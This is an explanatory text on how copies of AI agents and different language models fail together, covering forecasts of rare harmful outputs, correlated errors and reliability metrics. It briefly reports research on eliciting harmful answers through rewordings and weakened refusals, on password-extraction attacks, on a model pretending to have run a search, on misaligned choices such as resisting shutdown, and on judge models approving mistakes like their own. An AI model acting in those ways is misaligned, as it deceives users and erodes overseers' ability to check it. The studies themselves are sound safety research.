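Most borrowers stay solvent even in a severe recession because their incomes, debts and managers differ. In Vasicek's model with ρ = 0.20, about 85 percent of loans survive the worst year in 1,000. Copies of an agent have the same weights, and nothing comparable ensures that most of them survive a bad day. They can also all fail within an hour, while loan defaults usually build up over months.

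Lenders also had plentiful data on individual defaults. Moody's figures, which Li cites, show that 7 percent of companies rated B defaulted within a year and 29 percent within five. Bond prices gave a daily estimate of each company's risk. Serious agent failures have no comparable record and no market price, so an operator has less evidence than the rating agencies did.

The operator does have one advantage in being able to deliberately expose test copies to unusual conditions, whereas nobody could cause a nationwide fall in house prices to see which securities survived.

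## Forecasting one model's rare failures from small tests

An operator who tests some copies in an unusual condition wants to know what share of the whole fleet would fail in it. The operator can estimate this by sampling one model repeatedly on the same input, which shows roughly what many copies would do if they all received it. Researchers have also tried to forecast the riskiest of many thousands of inputs after testing only a few hundred.

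### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that a model produces a given bad behaviour when sampled once on that input. If 30 of 10,000 sampled answers to one request are harmful, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.3 percent. A test that samples only one answer would almost certainly miss this behaviour.

An agent's per-action failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all the inputs it meets. The example fleet's rate, one in a million, could arise in either of these ways:

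- Every input has an elicitation probability of one in a million.
- One input in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 10 percent, and the others have none.

While each copy works on its own inputs, the two fleets have identical failure statistics, averaging one failure a day. When all 10,000 copies receive the same input, the fleets differ. If the risk is spread evenly, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy fails. If it is concentrated, a dangerous input makes about 1,000 copies fail. The earlier formula for risk that varies from day to day also works for risk that varies between inputs. For two copies that receive the same randomly chosen input, it gives a correlation of zero in the even fleet and 0.1 in the concentrated one.

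### Forecasting the riskiest input

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether a small set of inputs can predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each. The elicitation probability of a request was the chance that a model would answer it with one particular harmful sentence. The researchers calculated this directly from the model's word probabilities, without sampling thousands of answers. The four models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their training as assistants.

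They divided the requests into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and much larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use. The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p in the test set into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score keeps rising with p but spaces out tiny probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test inputs that score at least as high. For the highest score in a set of 1,000, S is about 1 in 1,000.
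3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the expected highest score among n inputs, and convert that score back into a probability.

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 inputs. The line raises the score by about 0.41 each time inputs become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the input | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
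| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

No input in this test has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing harm, but the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 inputs will have a 1-in-60 chance.

The line should be straight if the scores have a Gumbel tail, as described in extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting this, by analogy with how models improve with more training, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it performs. They compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

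| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one sample per input | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

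The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives an operator false confidence. The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Larger test sets helped the straight-line method but barely changed the baseline.

Another experiment came closer to testing how a reckless agent behaves. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

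In these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The example fleet takes 365 million actions a year, so forecasting one year from 1,000 test inputs would require extending the line to 365,000 times the size of the test set, several hundred times the largest ratio in the experiments.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured elicitation probabilities by sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and drew 10,000 answers to each from five small open models, using no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, they took each model's most likely answer to each request.

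| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If each request were tested with only one answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would look equally safe. The last column counts a request if even one of 10,000 answers is harmful, so it doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies.

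With so many samples, rare mistakes by the judge could also matter. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63 percent of requests would appear in the last column even for a model that never misbehaved. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that. Even if every Olmo answer marked harmful was actually harmless, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. If the judge errs equally often on both models, that rate is far too low to explain the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

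Sampling 10,000 answers per input is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a method that draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. They made an unsafe version of each model by partly removing the internal signal associated with refusing requests. They sampled k answers from the unsafe version and calculated

Estimate = (1/k) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] over the harmful answers x,

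where p(x) is the probability of an answer under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives one half the time. In 500 samples, the original would probably produce none. The unsafe version would produce about 250, each with an average weight of 1 in 5,000, and the formula gives 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000.

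The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. These failures are more like an agent's ordinary errors. However, the main comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so nobody has checked the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe version of the model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end badly.

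Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent under the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate such jumps, but direct sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of 100 original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rewordings.

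Differences in wording between tasks usually keep an agent's copies from failing together. But when a company rewrites the template behind every task, the wording changes for all copies at once, and a test of the old template gives little reassurance about the new one.

### Where the risk is concentrated

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that rare errors can be heavily concentrated on a single input value. They took templates for school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In one template, 82 percent of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred in versions containing the fraction 2/7. For two other models, one value in a template accounted for 86 and 81 percent of errors. Errors were much more evenly spread in some other templates.

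The researchers also took a majority vote over repeated answers. Voting removed chance errors, so the remaining errors were even more concentrated on the inputs the model consistently got wrong. Copies that check one another have the same limit, as in the earlier example of the bank's fraud agents.

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single request was very risky, because many small probabilities added up. Such failures would stay scattered even if the copies received the same inputs.

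### The assumption of independent inputs

The forecasts assume that inputs in real use are independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both sets from one pool of requests. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen requests by multiplying probabilities as if the requests were independent. They checked this forecast on a random split of their reworded requests, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared on both sides of the split.

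A common cause can break the assumption in two ways. One is that copies share inputs, even if the inputs are of the usual kinds. Suppose every copy in the concentrated fleet from the start of this section processes the same 100 inputs each day, perhaps from one news feed. A dangerous input now arrives about once in 1,000 days, and about 1,000 copies then fail together. The average is still one failure a day, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not show that the failures now happen together.

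The other is that a software update or a new supplier brings a kind of input that the test didn't contain. The forecast can then be wrong about the average as well. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this can happen even when nothing changes over time, if the test set is too small to include a rare kind of input. In one experiment, users try to make a model reveal a password, and about 0.3 percent of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 almost always has at least one. The line is then fitted only to the milder prompts and comes out too low.

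The researchers designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but they also tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic. There they measured the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' method had tended to overestimate on prompts written by a single model, so its bias seems to depend on the inputs. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test set only from the mildest kind of password prompt and the deployment set from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

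Another test used a simple agent that moves through a grid towards a goal, where about 0.15 percent of layouts are full of traps. The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst cases fall on the forecast line, which cut the agent's squared forecast error by a factor of 14. This is useful if the operator can sample the dangerous kind of input during training, but it doesn't help with a condition nobody has thought of.

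### Tests on recent models and agents

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) checked forecasts of misbehaviour against real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later observed.

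The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the live product. Such differences would affect every copy in the same way, so testing more conversations wouldn't have fixed the error.

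To test agents, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the results of tool calls. When that model had access to the code as it stood at the time and records of past calls, a GPT-5.4 judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. Of these tests, this one is closest to real agent work, but it replays past sessions, so it won't include faults that first appear later. The researchers also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

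*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power, using as few as 200 queries and no access to the weights. But the prompts were artificial, and the results changed substantially with the method used to generate them. The paper presents the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in real use.

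### What sampling can bound

Sampling is most reliable for a single fixed input. If every copy receives the same input, only their random draws differ, and those are independent. The rule of three is therefore valid here, although it fails for a fleet's daily work. If 10,000 samples on one broken spreadsheet contain no failures, the elicitation probability is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. If all 10,000 copies then opened that spreadsheet, the operator could expect at most about three to fail. If 40 percent of the samples failed instead, the operator should expect about 4,000 failures.

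For an agent, though, the input includes everything in its session so far, and copies reach the spreadsheet with different histories. The operator would have to sample many histories and wordings as well, and the bound would cover only the range sampled. Importance sampling may help less in long sessions. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to several turns but didn't test this. The correction weights multiply at every turn, so a few samples could dominate the estimate.

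An operator also needs to know how often the broken spreadsheet turns up and how many copies open it on the same day. The operator can't learn either from the model's answers and has to look at the suppliers, software and customers that the copies share.

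## Do different models fail on the same tasks?

An operator worried about a flaw in one model's weights could run part of the fleet on another company's model, but this helps only if the two models fail on different tasks. Researchers test this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Most of the questions have a single right answer, unlike much of an agent's work. Researchers also still dispute how much agreement to expect from models that have nothing in common.

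### Monoculture

The worry about monoculture takes its name from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of crop can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied the idea to decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm, such as employers who screen applicants with the same software. They argued that even without a sudden shock, a shared algorithm can leave employers as a group with worse hires, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

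Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems with shared components would produce more outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets the same result, often a bad one, from every system. Their experiments supported this for shared training data, but gave mixed results for systems adapted from the same general-purpose model.

Some of the same researchers then studied commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), using an audit of nine systems from 2020 to 2022. The systems identified the sentiment of a text, the emotion on a face or the words in a spoken command, with three systems competing on each task. For each of eleven test sets, the researchers counted the items that all three systems got wrong. The table compares four of these counts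 with the product of the three failure rates, which is the result expected if the systems failed independently.

| Test set | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

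The measured rate of joint failure was higher than independence predicts in all eleven sets, and was often about half the failure rate of the best system. The gap between the measured and predicted rates was widest for the most accurate systems. Joint failure was five times as common as predicted on EXPW and more than 100 times as common on FLUENT.

Improved versions of a system rarely fixed these joint failures. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its mistakes on WAIMAI, but none were on items that both competitors had also failed. Across all the improvements in the audit, such items made up 27 percent of the systems' initial mistakes but only 10 percent of the mistakes they corrected.

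The systems may fail on the same items because the companies used similar training data, or because some items are hard. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups said the team couldn't separate these explanations because it knew nothing about the training data or the underlying models. The researchers also chose not to correct for difficulty, because an item that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person. They easily labelled faces that all three systems misread. People also fail on the same items. On a set of skin images, two dermatologists' judgements coincided more than three models' did.

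### How often two wrong models give the same answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The data are multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face, which covers mostly open models, and Stanford's Helm, which includes many commercial ones.

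| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching wrong answers, if models chose among them at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Matching wrong answers, measured | 42.3% | 60% |

A shared provider raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In a regression that accounted for these features, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average still matched more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on Helm. On Helm, therefore, two strong models from rival companies would be more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same company.

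Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and the firm Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An operator who compared the two models' answers would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

When two models work separately, what matters is how often both are wrong, and the match rate doesn't measure that. If two agents each delete a different wrong file, both have failed even though their mistakes don't match. Matching mistakes matter most when one model checks another or several models vote, as in the earlier example of the bank's fraud agents.

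Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would choose the same people. But some of the 20 percent may be unsuited to the job, and careful firms judging independently would reject them too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion, and cautions against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture.

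Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. They used a different measure, which builds on an older score for how far two models' results agree beyond chance:

Score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of questions would both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results would agree on 82 percent. If the results of two models with this accuracy actually agree on 91 percent, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues changed this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability each model gives to every option instead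 of only its top choice.

They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent. An agent that checks the work of a similar model may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

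### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-fail rate can't be calculated from figures for pairs of models, so Chen measured it directly by giving the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The all-fail rate sets a ceiling on several ways of combining models. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it, a vote takes the most common answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. Each of these methods returns an answer that one of the models gave. Chen's proof has two steps:

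1. On a question that every model gets wrong, every available answer is wrong, so any method that picks one of them is wrong too.
2. If this happens on a share β of questions, no such method can be right on more than 1 − β of them. A perfect router, which always finds a model with the right answer if there is one, would reach this ceiling.

On 330 competition mathematics questions, every model got the same 17 wrong (5.2 percent), so a router that sent each question to one of the models could score at most 94.8 percent. That is 11.2 points above the best single model, which scored 83.6 percent. About a third of that model's mistakes were on questions that every other model also got wrong. In a separate test on 15 models, four real routers captured almost none of the possible gain, because the wording of a question gave little sign of which model would answer it correctly. The routing limit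 doesn't apply to methods that combine several answers into a new one or pass the question to a person.

Chen then tested whether the measured correlations between pairs of models could have predicted the 5.2 percent. The first two predictions use a Gaussian copula, and the third uses a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence.

| Method | All-fail rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, one average correlation for all pairs | 2.1% |
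| Gaussian copula, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% |
| Measured | 5.2% |

The Clayton result suggests that the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence isn't the main problem. Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model fails, as in the common-shock model, and argues that a copula fitted to pairs underestimates how often this happens. The gap grows with the number of models, which fits this explanation. The prediction is right for two models by construction, but at 67 models the measured rate is about 2.5 times the single-correlation prediction.

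The prediction also depends heavily on which correlation goes into the formula. The models' right-or-wrong results had an average correlation of 0.53, but a Gaussian copula requires the correlation between the hidden scores behind those results, which was 0.78. (The same distinction applies in Vasicek's model of loan defaults.) Using 0.53 by mistake gives a prediction of 0.16 percent, and the measured rate is 32 times that. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

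With only 17 joint failures, the 95 percent range for the all-fail rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Even its lower end is above all three predictions. The rate was also very different for other kinds of question:

| Questions | Models | Every model wrong | All-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
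| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The last two rows use questions from the same set, but the last row removes the answer options. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models all guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 3 million. An agent at work normally has no list of options, so the written format is the closer match, but it is harder to grade. Chen used a panel of five language models as judges, and the all-fail rate ranged from 3.8 percent if one judge's approval was enough to 24.1 percent if all five had to approve. The judges may share blind spots with the models they grade.

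Chen's study is a single-author preprint, so it may not have had outside review. Chen kept only programming problems whose published solution passed the tests, but the paper doesn't describe any check of the mathematics answer key, where a wrong entry would make every model appear to fail. If the key were wrong for ten of the 17 mathematics problems that every model failed, the measured all-fail rate would drop to about 2.1 percent, although the correlations and predictions would drop too. Chen also left out versions of models that reason at length before answering, and these might solve some of the 17. Most importantly, the models answered questions and took no actions, so the rate at which all 67 fail a hard mathematics problem can't be used to estimate how often they would all delete the wrong database.

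### Which differences between models matter

Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether the way models write can predict which pairs will fail separately, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and measured the difference between every two models in two ways.

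Semantic distance compares the meanings of the answers. Compression distance uses an ordinary file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of one text and C(xy) the compressed size of two texts joined together, then

Distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each. If they share many patterns, the joined text might compress to 1,300 bytes, a distance of 0.3. If they share few, it might compress to 1,900, a distance of 0.9. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that scrambled versions of the same texts would predict. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text rather than which characters they use.

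The 38 models also answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair, the researchers measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. The correction accounted for how often the other 36 models gave that wrong answer to the same question, so that a common wrong answer would not make every pair look connected.

Pairs of models with a larger compression distance shared fewer wrong answers. With accuracy and semantic distance held constant, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared wrong answers was −0.216, with a 95 percent range from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Semantic distance had almost no relationship with shared failure when only accuracy was held constant. The chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers was 48 percent lower for the most different pairs by compression distance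 than for the most similar (0.086 versus 0.167).

A correlation of −0.216 is weak, however. It accounts for about 5 percent of the variation that accuracy and meaning leave unexplained, and even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance predicts. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, greater compression distance was mildly associated with more shared failure. An operator could use the method to compare commercial models without access to their weights, but nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group more reliable. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, which they note could increase or reduce the differences.

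### How much agreement should unrelated models show?

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models share nothing except the questions. Suppose each model gets 5 percent of the easy half of a test wrong and 55 percent of the hard half wrong, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30 percent of questions overall, so if their mistakes were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9 percent. Instead, both are wrong on about 15 percent, the average of 0.05² and 0.55², and the error correlation is 0.30.

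Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this problem affects much of the evidence. Two of them helped to build that evidence: Raghavan wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture with Kleinberg, and Garg worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In their version,

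P(right) = N(a × θ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and N is the share of the bell curve below a value, as in Vasicek's model. When the researchers gave every question the same difficulty, the models seemed strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

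This doesn't prove that the models are unrelated, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models' mistakes. In another test, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common. The models appeared to have no excess correlation, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign that the question was hard. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of results look independent. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several.

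Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions for the two leaderboards. On Helm, they can't tell from the data whether the models share weaknesses beyond what the questions' difficulty explains. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of models, they found two clusters that matched developers and model families better than strengths in particular subjects. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

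The baseline matters even more in a study of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

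Much of that 0.77 could come from how error is defined. Both errors contain the same outcome, so they tend to move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who each picked a random number between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. The human figures come from other research, which may have measured error differently. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Spiro looked for signs that such biases had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found none, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

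The dispute over baselines affects estimates of excess correlation, but not the number of questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models got Chen's 17 questions wrong, whether because the questions were hard or because of something in how developers build models. Switching to a different family of models may help if the weakness belongs to one family, but not if the question is too hard for all current models. In that case, the operator has to keep such work away from agents or have a person check it.

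Agents can fail together because they face hard tasks at the same time, even if item response theory finds no excess correlation between them after allowing for difficulty. Difficulty acts like the varying daily risk in the mixture models described earlier. For example, a supplier's new file format could give every agent a hard task on the same morning.

### Another model or another copy

Chen also compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Errors in separate samples from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, while the average error correlation between six models of similar accuracy was 0.42. By the formula for effective sample size, any number of answers with a correlation of 0.80 gives no more information than 1.25 independent answers. With a correlation of 0.42, the limit is 2.4.

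Most of the benefit seems to come from using a different model, whichever company made it. In Chen's group of 15 models, pairs from the same provider correlated at 0.40 on average on the difficult questions, compared with 0.38 for pairs from different providers. On a broader and easier mix of questions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. The benefit is smaller on some tasks. On competition mathematics, the correlation between different models of similar accuracy was 0.59, which lowers the limit from 2.4 to 1.7.

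## What agent reliability scores reveal and hide

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of checking the results. τ-bench, from 2024, simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes records in a database and must follow written rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The usual score is the mean success rate, or accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, Princeton researchers said that benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on this kind of measure.

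A mean success rate can't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few. Two invented agents illustrate the difference:

- Agent A succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task.
- Agent B always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always fails on the other 10 percent.

Both have a mean success rate of 90 percent.

### Success on every try

The τ-bench paper also used a stricter score, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k tries at the same task. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. A more lenient score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k tries succeeds.

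| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All eight tries succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight tries succeeds (pass@8) | 99.999999% | 90% |
| All eight tries fail | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |

Researchers usually treat pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability. For a fleet, 100 percent minus pass@k also gives the chance that k copies all fail when given the same task. Agent B has the better pass^8, but eight copies of it are 10 million times as likely to all fail as eight copies of the other agent.

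### Twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by six researchers at Princeton, measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, categories borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

To score agents A and B on all twelve, suppose every task is a refund. In a successful run, the agent looks up the booking, checks the refund rules, asks the customer to confirm, and pays. In a failed run, it skips the rule check and pays the wrong amount, a violation of medium severity. All successful runs cost the same. Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests each lower both agents' accuracy from 90 to 81 percent. Agent A always states 90 percent confidence, while agent B states 100 percent on tasks it can do and 0 percent on the others.

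| Metric | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.64 | 1 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix | Similarity of the types of action between runs | 0.98 | 1 |
| Trajectory consistency, order | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | 0.96 | 1 |
| Resource consistency | How little cost and time vary between runs | 1 | 1 |
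| Fault robustness | Accuracy during tool failures, divided by normal accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure | 0.5 | 1 |
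| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.91 | 1 |
| Compliance | Share of runs without a violation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A's score for order, for example, is 1 − 0.18 × 0.25, or about 0.96. Two of its runs on the same task end differently 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). When they do, deleting one action turns the four-action run into the three-action one, and that action is a quarter of the longer run.

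The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Agents A and B are equally accurate, but A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.97.

Robustness scores compare averages, so they don't show which tasks a change breaks. Suppose that after a change of data format, agent A fails a little more often on every task, while agent B fails every time on one in ten of the tasks it used to handle. Both agents score 0.9, but in a fleet, copies of B would all fail on the same tasks, which would look like a common-cause failure.

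Compliance and harm severity form a separate safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Both agents score 0.95. Reporting this score separately is meant to keep rare catastrophes from being averaged away, but the score is itself an average. An agent that commits a violation of maximum severity in one run out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in four runs out of 100. Severity also can't exceed 1, so losing one customer's data and losing a whole company's data could count the same.

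### Results for 15 models

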